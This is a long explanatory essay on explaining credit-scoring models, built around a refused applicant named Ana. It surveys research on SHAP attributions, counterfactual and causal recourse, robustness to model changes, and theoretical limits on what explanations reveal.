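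The average output over all four possible inputs is 0.75. If the first feature is known first, it raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. If the second is known first, it raises the expected output to 1.25, and the first feature then lowers it to 1. The first feature's changes of +0.25 and −0.25 average to 0, so it scores 0. The second feature scores 0.25, although it makes no difference once the first is known.

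The null-player rule doesn't prevent this. It gives zero to a feature that never contributes, but, as Raskutti and colleagues stress, a zero doesn't prove that a feature never contributed. In Ana's model with a single baseline applicant, a feature's contributions can't cancel because each feature can only push the score one way. Létoffé and colleagues construct smooth models in which contributions can cancel, so the problem isn't limited to yes-or-no features.

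Huang and Marques-Silva compare SHAP scores with a logical standard. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one of the smallest sets of features whose values guarantee the output however the remaining features vary. All other features are irrelevant. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7 percent of them, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9 percent, an irrelevant feature got the highest score.

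The 61.7 percent figure makes the fault look more common than it is, because each function has 16 inputs and one bad input is enough to count against it. Across individual inputs, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one in about 10 percent of cases and ranked first in 0.16 percent. Most of these functions are also very different from any model that someone would train. The exercise proves that the fault exists but does not show how often it would affect a loan applicant.

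A defender of SHAP could reply that relevance and attribution measure different things. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva answer that reversing a prediction never requires changing an irrelevant feature, so a positive score for such a feature is bound to mislead. The defender could then draw on Raskutti and colleagues, who distinguish several legitimate meanings of "irrelevant" and argue that a method should be judged against the meaning it targets.

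Ana's case suggests that both sides have a point. Suppose nobody who applies to the bank earns more than €45,000. With Ana's debts and her one year in the job, even the best-paid applicant would score 45 − 42 + 2 − 10 = −5, so her income is irrelevant to the refusal. Yet its bar is −8 with the first baseline. The bar is correct for the score, because her lower income reduced it by 8 points. But if she takes the bar as a reason for the decision, she will draw the wrong conclusion, and a bank that prints it under "reasons for refusal" encourages that mistake.

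### Corrected scores

In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributed the problem to the value function alone. Its fix keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the average output with a yes-or-no test: v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the outcome, and 0 if they don't. A feature then scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

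If no applicant earns more than €45,000, Ana's debts and time in the job together guarantee the refusal, and no single feature does. The corrected scores are then 0 for income and 1/2 each for debt and job. If some applicants earn €60,000, a high enough income could get her approved, so only all three features together guarantee the refusal. Each then gets 1/3, and three equal scores would not help anyone. The corrected version replaces the choice of a baseline with a choice of which applicants are possible.

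According to Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, another drawback is that feature sets that do not guarantee the outcome add nothing to the score. Yet these sets contain information about which changes would reverse the outcome, so Huang and colleagues propose two further scores that take them into account.

A tool called nuSHAP estimates the corrected scores. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using an overlap measure from 0 to 1 that focuses on the top few features. The average was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, below 0.4 on US census data, and 0 on images of handwritten digits. They report "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the iris dataset but fair for most of the rest. The comparison can't show which ranking is better, since the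 two tools compute different quantities. For complex models, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases, so "guaranteed" means only that the sample contains no exception. How to compute the scores exactly is still an open problem.

### From a bar to a decision

Ana is 14 points short, and her first chart has a bar of −17 for debt. Reducing her debts to the baseline's 30 percent would raise her score by 22 points, not 17, bringing it to 8. Having four years in the job would raise it by 16, not 11. The bars differ from these gains because each one averages a feature's effect over situations in which some, all or none of the other features have already changed, while Ana would be starting from her real situation. Together, the bars divide the 36 points between her and someone who cleared the threshold by 22, rather than the 14 points she lacks.

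The second chart is even more misleading. Income has by far the longest bar, yet she would need to earn another €14,000 a year to get the loan if her debt percentage stayed the same. Debt has a bar of only −9, but lowering her debt percentage by four percentage points would be enough.

A bar may not even show which way to change a feature to raise the score. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the score is 2 − (x − 1)², and x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone at x = 1 scores 2, the maximum, against an average of 0, so x gets a bar of +2. Any change in x would lower this person's score, but someone who wants a higher score might reasonably take the positive bar as a reason to raise x further.

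The bars also don't show whether the bank should be using a feature. Time in the job would get the same −11 if someone at the bank had added it on a hunch and it didn't predict repayment. A score of zero isn't reassuring either. If ethnicity isn't an input to the model, interventional SHAP gives it a score of zero even when postcode acts as a proxy for it, and the postcode's bar doesn't show that it is a proxy.

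## How counterfactual explanations are found, and when their advice works

A counterfactual explanation shows Ana how far her figures would have to move for the bank to approve her, which a SHAP chart doesn't. With everything else held fixed, she would get the loan if her debt payments fell from 42 to 38 percent of her income, if she had been in her job for three years instead of one, or if she earned €50,000 instead of €36,000. Each of these changes brings her score to exactly 0.

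Many other changes would work. For example, debt payments of 40 percent together with two years in the job give 36 − 40 + 4 = 0. A bank that wants to print one sentence has to pick one change, and the usual rule is to pick the one that alters Ana's current values as little as possible. Wachter and colleagues included this rule in their description of an ideal counterfactual.

### Searching for the nearest approval

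Training a model means adjusting its internal weights until its outputs fit past cases. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the applicant instead. They look for the altered application x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is Ana's real application, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, y′ is the score she needs, and d measures distance. The first term penalises missing the target score, and the second penalises changes to Ana's application. The software finds the x′ with the smallest total, raises λ to increase the penalty for missing the target, and repeats until the score is close enough to y′. It does this from several random starting points, because a search can get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

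This procedure follows the model's slopes, which suits neural networks. A model made of decision trees has no useful slopes, since its output stays flat and then jumps. For a single tree, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, started at the rejected applicant's leaf, looked for nearby leaves with an approval outcome, and listed the conditions that differed.

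Other programs work on any model. Some test invented applicants at increasing distances from the real one until the model approves one. Others repeatedly alter and recombine the best candidates. Neither approach is guaranteed to find the nearest approval. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) also lists a method based on logic solvers that does guarantee closeness.

### What counts as close

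Income, debt and time in the job come in different units, so the software has to convert them before it can add up the changes. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between an applicant's value and the median value. A change therefore counts for less if applicants vary widely on that feature. Suppose the MAD is 8 for income (in thousands of euros) and 6 for debt payments (in percentage points). The nearest approval then depends on how much past applicants varied in their time in the job:

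| Change | Distance if the job MAD is 2 years | Distance if the job MAD is 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Debt from 42 to 38 percent | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Job from 1 to 3 years | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Income from €36,000 to €50,000 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Two banks could use the same formula to score Ana and still give her different advice. She needs either a drop of four percentage points, which means paying €120 less a month on her debts, or two more years in her job. The drop is the closer change if a bank counts one year as more than two percentage points, and waiting is closer if it counts a year as less. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call scaling by the spread of the data somewhat arbitrary, because the spread doesn't show how hard a change would be for the applicant. If Ana needs the loan this spring, waiting won't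 help her, however short the distance. In a pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues, people's choices between two counterfactuals matched plain distance in only about 64 percent of cases.

The result also depends on how the software adds up the changes. If one year counts as two percentage points, then cutting debt alone, waiting alone, and the mixed change to 40 percent and two years all have a distance of 4. If the software squares each change before adding, the single changes score 16 and the mixed one only 8. Squaring therefore favours many small changes, while plain addition tends to leave most features unchanged, which shortens the sentence in the letter.

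Wachter and colleagues show that a poorly chosen distance measure can produce impossible advice. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. With squared, unscaled distances, one student with a grade-point average of 2.7 would have needed an 8.4. With the MAD formula, the same student would have needed an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3, with the grade-point average unchanged.

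### Rules for the search

The first searches in that experiment also gave race values such as −0.3 and 0.9, although the column held only 0 or 1. The researchers had to restrict the search to those two values. Later methods add many more restrictions of this kind.

Plausibility rules keep the altered applicant similar to people who exist. They matter because the mathematics used to find counterfactuals also produces adversarial images, in which a change too small to see makes a model mislabel a picture. The altered image is very close to the original but not quite like any real photograph.

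Feasibility rules concern what this applicant can do. Ana's age can only go up, and she can't change her place of birth. Karimi and colleagues add a middle category for features that can change, but that nobody can change directly, such as a credit score. Plenty of people like Ana have better credit scores, so a higher one is plausible, but telling her to raise it doesn't tell her what to do. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) lets each person set their own limits, either as strict bans (hard constraints) or as preferences (soft constraints).

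A bank can also offer several counterfactuals and let Ana choose. The software can find them by searching from different starting points, or by excluding each combination of features it finds and searching again. According to Huang and Grote, one philosophical case for recourse rests on giving people real options, which requires advice to be both varied and feasible.

These aims conflict. The most plausible alternative may be far away, and the nearest may require changing five things at once. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing the methods, concludes that no single measure can rank them. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes changes that are sufficient for another outcome from changes that are necessary for it, and finds that nearly all existing methods produce only one type of sufficient change. Ana's three sentences each describe a change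 of this type. None of the three changes is necessary, since either of the others would do, but a letter with only one of them could easily make her think that change was necessary.

### When no change would help

Some applicants can't get approved whatever they do. If a search finds nothing for them, most methods can't tell whether the search failed or no solution exists. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, solved this for linear models, which add up weighted features, and for rule-based models that can be rewritten in that form. Their problem is

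minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = approve and a in A(x)

The action a lists the change to each feature, and A(x) contains only the changes open to this person. Restricting each feature to a limited grid of values makes the problem solvable by integer programming, a standard method for choosing among discrete options. In the paper's experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest action or prove that no available action would reverse the decision. Repeated runs produce a "flipset", a table of alternative changes that would each reverse the decision.

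Even a model simple enough to read can leave people with no way to change its decision. A linear model offers everyone a way to be approved if it uses only features people can change and doesn't give everyone the same answer. If it also uses one feature they can't change, some people may have no way. Ustun and colleagues tested this on the records of 30,000 credit card clients by varying a setting that makes the model use fewer features. Accuracy hardly changed, but the stricter settings left some people with no way to be approved and nearly doubled the median difficulty of getting approved for the rest. The obstacle was a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted. The researchers suggest recording only recent defaults, so that a default would stop counting against someone after enough time.

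That kind of check takes little effort, and a lender should run it in the design stage, when it can still choose another model. But a route to approval that passes the check may be useless in practice. For example, a model passes if it would approve someone who earns $50,000 a year only once they earned $1 million. For models that can't be put in linear form, Ustun and colleagues suggest using a linear model to approximate the original near the applicant, as LIME does, but the solver can then no longer prove that no route exists.

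### From a changed figure to an action

The bank's letter could give €50,000 as the income Ana needs, but that figure assumes her debt percentage stays at 42. She pays €1,260 a month, and if her income rises while the payments stay the same, the percentage falls. An income of about €37,900 is then enough, because her debts take 39.9 percent of it, the 10-point deduction disappears, and her score reaches 0. She needs to earn about €1,900 more a year, rather than the €14,000 more implied by the letter.

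How she gets the money matters as well. Barocas and colleagues point out that a new job raises income but resets the time in the job, while an applicant who waits for a raise gains on both. With Ana's payments unchanged, the results are:

| What Ana does | Income | Debt share | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a raise now | €37,900 | 39.9 percent | 1 | 0.0 |
| Moves to a new job at that pay | €37,900 | 39.9 percent | 0 | −2.0 |
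| Moves to a slightly better-paid job | €38,900 | 38.9 percent | 0 | 0.0 |
| Gets a raise after another year | €37,000 | 40.9 percent | 2 | 0.1 |

If the bank's letter mentions only income, Ana hasn't been told that time in the job also counts. She might take the new job in the second row, do better on debt than she thinks she needs to, and still be refused. Barocas and colleagues suggest no easy fix, because a short explanation has to leave something out. Ustun and colleagues would add to the explanation a list of features that must not change.

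Karimi and colleagues propose searching for actions instead of altered applications. This requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature responds when others change. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. The ordinary counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if the applicant would save 30 percent of any raise, a raise to $85,000 would also increase savings to $28,000. That is enough for approval, since 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

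The calculation has three steps. In Ana's case, the software first works out what is fixed about her, which is her yearly payments of €15,120. It then sets her income to the new value. Finally, it recalculates everything that depends on income, which gives a debt percentage of 39.9, and runs the bank's model on the result. The software searches for the easiest action that leads to an approval under this calculation.

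Karimi and colleagues prove that, if the causal model is right, the least demanding action found this way is never more demanding than one taken from an ordinary counterfactual. In their test on German credit data, the nearest counterfactual for one 32-year-old man was to be six years older, while their method advised him to wait one year and ask for $800 less. For 50 refused applicants, the ordinary advice was on average 39 percent more demanding with one type of model and 65 percent more with another. These percentages come from a formula that adds up scaled changes, so they don't measure anybody's actual effort.

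Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out because accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and because someone checking their file for a wrong entry needs to see the effect of that entry alone. These reasons justify using counterfactuals to find errors well, but justify using them to give advice poorly. In Ana's case the bank doesn't even need a causal model, because her debt percentage is calculated by dividing by her income.

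Other links are less certain. People may save 30 percent of their income on average, but the applicant may save more or less. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also reports a method for finding advice that is likely to work using only the causal graph, which shows what affects what but not by how much. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) covers cases where even the graph is uncertain. It compares two algorithms on the same simulated applicants. In a simple linear setting, the second algorithm's advice had an average cost of 4.62, compared with 4.96 for the first.

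A causal model of the loan file doesn't cover the rest of Ana's life. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance, but whose lender advises staying in the current job. They also note that a bank sets the interest rate as well as deciding whether to lend. The bank could choose the counterfactual that leads Ana to its most profitable loan, and she wouldn't know that a different change would have got her a cheaper one.

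### Improving the score without improving the borrower

Ana could borrow from her brother to pay off part of a bank loan. Her recorded debt payments would fall to 38 percent and the bank would approve her, although she would still owe as much as before.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, where the model's decision changes, from improvement, where the fact it is trying to predict changes. Counterfactuals aim only at acceptance. So does the method of Karimi and colleagues, since it models how features affect one another but leaves out whether the person will repay. König and colleagues instead look for

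the cheapest action a for which P(Y = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ

Y = 1 means the person is truly qualified, for instance that they would repay. The term do(a) means the person carries out action a, and γ is the required probability of success. The paper proves that, with a suitably accurate model, the chance of acceptance is then at least (γ − t)/(1 − t), where t is the probability threshold at which the model approves people. If γ is 0.95 and t is 0.5, this is 0.9.

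One of their simulations predicts programming skill from causes, such as a degree, and from signs, such as activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The two acceptance-based methods recommended that every applicant make their GitHub profile look better, for example by adding more commits (recorded code changes), and almost nobody became qualified. The improvement-based method recommended a degree or work experience.

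This is better for the employer but more work for the applicant. König and colleagues concede that the easier advice benefits the person who receives it, and that gaming may be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose. Their main reply is that the easier advice often stops working.

### When the bank changes the model

The nearest counterfactual is right on the threshold, because anything further would be a larger change than necessary. Suppose Ana spends months cutting her debt payments to 38 percent and now scores 0, but the bank has meanwhile raised its threshold from 0 to 2. The bank will refuse her again.

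Robust methods search for advice that still works if the model changes by a certain amount. For Ana, that could mean aiming for 36 percent, which gives her a score of 2 but requires her to cut her monthly payments by €180 instead of €120. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (2026) plots this trade-off between the effort advice requires and its validity for several methods. The bank has to decide how much extra effort to ask of everyone to protect those who would otherwise fall just short.

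A margin may not be enough if the bank retrains the model. In their 2022 experiments, König and colleagues fitted new models of similar accuracy to the same data. The new models were unlikely to accept people who had followed acceptance-based advice, but they accepted people who had followed improvement-based advice at about the same rate as the original model.

The advice itself can also cause the change. If thousands of applicants start padding their GitHub profiles, activity there stops being a sign of skill, and a retrained model will give it no weight. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, using simulations that included one based on real college admissions data. In the admissions simulation, retraining cut the acceptance rate among people who had followed the advice by nearly 80 percent, both for ordinary counterfactuals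 and for the causal method that aims at acceptance. The rate stayed the same in every setting for improvement-based advice. The researchers had deliberately made the superficial changes easier, so the 80 percent drop shows how bad the problem can get but doesn't measure how common it is.

They also prove that acting on real causes doesn't always help. In one constructed example, 55 percent of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the employer accepts anyone with at least an even chance of being qualified. Rejected applicants then get degrees as advised, but only about 18 percent of them become qualified, because they were less able to begin with. Once these applicants make up a fifth of the data, the retrained model rejects everybody with a degree, including those who had one all along. Under further assumptions about how the data arise, advice to act only on causes is safe.

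Barocas and colleagues report a simpler remedy from Wachter and colleagues, who want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise. If Ana does what the letter says, the bank would have to lend to her even if its model has changed. That would protect her, but König and colleagues object that if following the advice doesn't make her more likely to repay, the promise commits the bank to a decision it knows is wrong. They want banks to recommend only changes that make repayment more likely, which any accurate model should recognise. A bank could combine the two proposals by recommending only changes it believes will help an applicant repay, and honouring that advice until a stated date.

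In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) change the model along with the advice. Their software predicts how applicants will respond, retrains the scoring rule on the applicants' predicted new data, and repeats this until the rule stops changing. On Taiwanese credit card data, the rule settled within a few rounds. On simulated loan data, it failed to settle when applicants responded strongly, although a slower version of the procedure kept making progress. The more strongly applicants responded, the more the method improved on ordinary training. However, the proof guarantees a stable result only for responses far weaker than those tested, and the method assumes that the causal model is known. Like König and colleagues, they simulated applicants' reactions and did not test the advice on real borrowers.

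### Who has further to go

Two groups can have the same approval rate while one faces advice that is much harder to follow. Ustun and colleagues measured this difficulty with a score based on rank. A score of 0.2 means the person must move past 20 percent of the population on at least one feature.

Researchers trained one credit model on a full dataset and another on the same data without anyone under 35, to mimic lenders' lack of records on young people. Both models approved 10 percent of applicants. For the typical young adult, the difficulty of making the changes needed for approval was scored at 0.14 with the first model and 0.66 with the second. The difference was smaller in other age groups. In a separate test on German data, the difficulty differed between men and women with similar predicted risk, although the model didn't use gender.

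A lender can run this audit before it uses a model, and can check its training data for missing groups if the result is uneven. But the measure assumes by default that every feature is equally hard to change for everyone. Cutting €120 a month from debt payments is easy for an applicant with savings but may be impossible for one without. An audit that ignores this difference could miss the people with the fewest options. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* studies how such personal limits affect assessments of fairness.

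### What the advice gives away

Each counterfactual reveals a point on the boundary between approval and refusal. If the bank's formula had no 10-point deduction, a competitor could reconstruct the whole boundary from Ana's three single-feature counterfactuals. With the deduction, a competitor who assumed a linear rule would correctly infer that a year in the job offsets two percentage points of debt, but would underestimate the weight of income by a factor of 3.5. A few more counterfactuals from other applicants would expose the mistake.

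According to Barocas and colleagues, offering many counterfactuals, or a form in which Ana can try out her own figures, solves several of the problems with a one-sentence explanation but reveals the model sooner. Ustun and colleagues propose calculating the minimum number of counterfactuals that someone would need to copy a model, so that a lender can judge the risk. Huang and Grote would let people test a limited number of changes of their own. But a limit for each applicant won't stop a group from pooling its answers, and Ustun and colleagues mention a crowdsourced attempt to reverse-engineer the SCHUFA score.

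Counterfactuals can expose personal data. Some methods pick the nearest real applicant whom the model approved, so a detailed explanation may disclose that person's data. Using invented applicants avoids this but can still leak information. Models' predictions are often more confident for cases in the training data, which places those cases further from the decision boundary. An unusually distant counterfactual can therefore hint that a person's record was in the training data, which would be damaging to the person if the dataset consisted of defaulters. Training with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit the influence of any one record, reduces the risk but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

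The applicant may have to give up privacy as well. The bank would need to know about Ana's health, family and plans to work out which change would be easiest for her. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the bank would intrude on her life to give her more control over it. They compare it with hiring a lawyer, to whom people also tell private things in return for advice. But a lawyer, unlike the bank, has a duty to act in the client's interest.

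## How much an explanation reveals about the model

Infinitely many models could produce the explanation that Ana receives. She may want to use it to predict how the model would treat her if her figures were different, or how it treats other people. Whether she can depends on what she already knows about the model.

### Which models still fit

Günther and colleagues, in a version of their paper revised in November 2026, built a mathematical test around that prior knowledge. They start with a family of models, F, which contains every model the recipient considers possible, such as all linear formulas or all decision trees. Ana's score of −14 rules out the members of F that would have given her a different score. Her explanation may rule out more:

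F_predict = all g in F with g(x) = f(x)

F_explain = all g in F_predict that fit the explanation E(f, x)

Here f is the bank's model, x is Ana's application, g is any model that might be the bank's, and E(f, x) is the explanation Ana received.

Almost any explanation rules out a few models. A decision tree's score stays flat except where it jumps, so its slope at Ana's position is normally zero. Telling her that the slope is zero rules out only trees that jump at exactly her income, debt percentage or time in the job, which is no use to her. Günther and colleagues therefore require an informative explanation to rule out some way of scoring other applicants that Ana's own score left open. They compare the patterns of scores that the models in F_predict could give a random sample of applicants with the patterns that the models in F_explain could give the same applicants. The explanation is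 informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample for which F_explain allows fewer patterns.

If Ana knows that the model is linear, she can work out the whole formula from her score and its three slopes. But she can learn nothing from the slopes if she knows only that the model is very close to linear, because a wiggle too small to change anyone's score noticeably could produce any slope at her exact position.

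The results for the main methods are:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes at the applicant's position | any differentiable function (one with a slope everywhere) | slopes are limited and change only gradually |
| SHAP, interventional version | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited, or slopes are limited and the letter gives the counterfactual's score |
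| Counterfactual proven to be the nearest | none of these families | the model belongs to any of these families |

Suppose Ana's letter says she would be approved at 38 percent debt. Any model that gives Ana −14, whatever scores it gives a thousand other applicants, can be changed to approve applications in a tiny region around her altered application that contains none of the thousand. The changed model fits Ana's score and her letter, and it gives the other applicants the same scores as before. An ordinary counterfactual like this one therefore doesn't rule out any pattern of scores for them. A deep tree has room for the extra region, but a shallow tree has few leaves, and using one for the counterfactual means fewer remain for other applicants.

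Proof that the counterfactual is the nearest one prevents the trick. Every application closer to Ana's than the counterfactual must then be refused too, so she learns about a whole region instead of one point. Solvers based on logic or integer programming can guarantee this for some types of model, so Günther and colleagues go too far when they say that no practical implementation does. A bank that used such a solver could say so in the letter.

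The theorems also assume that features vary continuously, so that two applicants almost never share an exact value. The SHAP proof depends on this, because SHAP scores reflect the model's overall average output and its output for people who share at least one value with Ana. Loan files record many features in whole years or as yes or no, so the proof doesn't apply to them as it stands.

### One bar, two opposite models

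Ana might only want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that she can't be sure of even this from a SHAP bar if the model may be moderately complex. The theorem covers every method with two properties. The features' scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and in a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score must depend only on its own function.

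For any behavior near Ana and any attribution score for a feature, there is a model that has both. A bar of −8 for income could come from a model in which more income helps Ana or from one in which it hurts her, because the model's behavior between her and the baseline can make up the rest of the −8. If someone uses the bar to judge whether the model's output rises or falls with income near Ana, their chances of recognizing a rising model and of recognizing a falling one add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than tossing a coin.

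Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature or lowering it, within a tenth of its range, would give the higher output on average. SHAP was close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain slopes sometimes did much better, but not reliably. The task suits local methods better than SHAP, which makes comparisons with a baseline that may be far away, but it is also the task Ana has in mind when she reads the chart.

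Their alternative is to query the model directly. Suppose a feature may affect the output by at least ε somewhere within a range δ, and the model's slope never exceeds L. Then n random trials detect the effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, then 22 trials give a 90 percent chance. Testing ten features at once takes far more trials, roughly 20,000 in the paper's example, but a bank's software can still run them easily. A what-if form lets Ana run a few such trials by hand. The limit on slopes makes the trials reliable, but it doesn't do the same for SHAP, because the impossibility proof also applies to models with limited slopes.

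### When methods disagree

Data scientists who compare several methods on one prediction often get conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often run into this. Most counted it as disagreement if two methods named different top features, ranked them differently, or gave a feature opposite signs. Almost none compared the numbers, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's shares are on different scales.

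Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 features compared with seven in COMPAS. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting charts and asked which they would rely on, 86 percent of the answers either followed an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or showed that the practitioner didn't know.

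*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) reports a similar split in more recent measurements on credit data, using a model trained on 32,581 loan applications. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but only one of their top three, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh in SHAP. If a bank listed three or four reasons in a letter, most of them would depend on which of the two methods it used.

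Sarpong and Commey reply that methods that compute different quantities should give different answers, so disagreement proves nothing until someone checks that they use the same output, baseline and way of filling in missing features. *GRANITE* (2026) supports part of this by tracing disagreement to correlated features and interactions, and it looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree. This helps an analyst who can see the settings, but Ana gets only one chart and has nothing to compare it with.

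Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems. *XALIGN* (2026) found that LIME and two versions of SHAP sometimes gave opposite signs on German credit data, and it treats agreement as a practical indication that an explanation is robust. But LIME and KernelSHAP both generate artificial applicants by combining features as if they were independent, so they can agree because of this shared flaw.

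Explanations can also disagree when the method stays the same but the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings across five models on 24 datasets, using only cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4 percent of 93,510 comparisons, the rankings had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and a linear one, although some of that gap may come from using TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the linear model.

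Thackshanaramana presents this as a lottery for the person affected. It is also evidence that SHAP reveals something about the model that the prediction doesn't, since models that agree about a person can reach that result differently. Ana's chart therefore applies only to the model it was made from, and other accurate models may refuse her for different reasons. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit: when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete.

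### What a bank could promise

The models that banks use are not arbitrary functions. A bank knows how deep its trees are, and an auditor with access to the model can check the depth. So a defender of explanations could accept every theorem above and ask the bank to state the limit in the letter, as Günther and colleagues suggest.

The limit has to be tight enough to be useful. Pratama and Tseng's credit model includes 1,650 trees, each at most eight levels deep, whose outputs feed into a neural network. If the bank just added the trees together, the equivalent single tree could have up to 10,450 levels. The informativeness proof for trees requires more applicants than leaves. A tree with three levels has at most eight leaves, so nine applicants are enough. With 10,450 levels, the possible number of leaves has more than 3,000 digits, so nobody could use the bank's statement, even though it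 would be true and easy to verify.

A limit on how fast the score can change wouldn't work for Ana's model, because her score jumps by 10 points as her debts fall to 40 percent. It could work for a smooth model if the counterfactual scores above the threshold. If the altered application scores 6 points above the threshold and the score can't change by more than 3 points per unit of distance, everyone within two units of that application also gets the loan. But the usual search stops right at the threshold, so the guarantee covers only the altered application itself.

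A promise about direction would suit this bank better. The bank could promise that more income, a lower debt percentage or more time in the job never lowers the score, which is true of its formula. Common software for training boosted trees can enforce such a rule. The counterfactual of 38 percent debt then applies to everyone with an income of at least €36,000, debt payments of at most 38 percent and at least a year in the job. This passes the test for an informative explanation, although Günther and colleagues don't study this kind of limit. It also shows Ana that she would lose the guarantee if she changed employers, because she would no longer have a year in the job.

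### What many explanations add together

Günther and colleagues prove that an auditor can't solve the problem by collecting thousands of explanations if the model may be arbitrarily complex. Each explanation constrains only a part of the model, and that part can be as small as one likes, so any finite number of explanations can hold while the model does something else almost everywhere. Their test counts only evidence that rules models out, and ignores evidence that makes some models much less likely. They leave a probabilistic version for future work.

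Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested how much explanations reveal about trained models in practice. For each feature, they averaged the SHAP or LIME scores of people with similar values of that feature, which gave them a curve. They added up the curves to predict the model's output for people the explanations had never covered, then compared these predictions with the actual output. On real datasets, where features depend on one another, predictions based on SHAP were closer to the model's than those based on the other methods they tested.

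They also built curves from the model's predictions alone. These did worse than the curves from every explanation method, which suggests that a large set of explanations adds information beyond the decisions themselves. But they tested only one simple way of using the predictions, and a more flexible program might have learned as much from them. Either way, the information comes from a large collection of cases. The bank has such a collection and can give an auditor access to it, but Ana has only her own case.

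### Publishing the model instead

Readable models, which Rudin argued for in a 2019 journal article, would make most of this unnecessary. If the bank prints its formula, Ana knows exactly which model it uses and can calculate the result for any figures she likes. Rudin argues that a readable model is likely to exist because many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well, and a large collection of good models probably includes a simple one. Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well. A milder proposal would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

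The theorems strengthen this case but don't settle it. Günther and colleagues suspect that useful local explanations for everyone are possible only if the model "is already simple", and a bank with a simple model could often just publish it. But some models, such as a hundred trees that obey the promise about direction, are simple enough for a useful guarantee and still too long to read.

A readable model also has to be shown in full. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, so a bank could print three curves for Ana. A SHAP chart of that model shows only how far each curve is above or below its average at Ana's value for that feature. Günther and colleagues prove that such a chart is uninformative if the curves can have any shape.

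How much accuracy the bank loses by using a readable model depends heavily on which one it tries. Pratama and Tseng measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. Logistic regression, the traditional linear method, reached 0.866, a random forest 0.940 and their full system 0.954. At the thresholds they chose, logistic regression would have refused 570 of the 5,095 people in the test data who repaid, compared with 44 for the random forest and 40 for the full system. A clear formula doesn't justify wrongly refusing about 500 more people. However, the full system is far more complicated than the random forest and would have wrongly refused only four fewer people.

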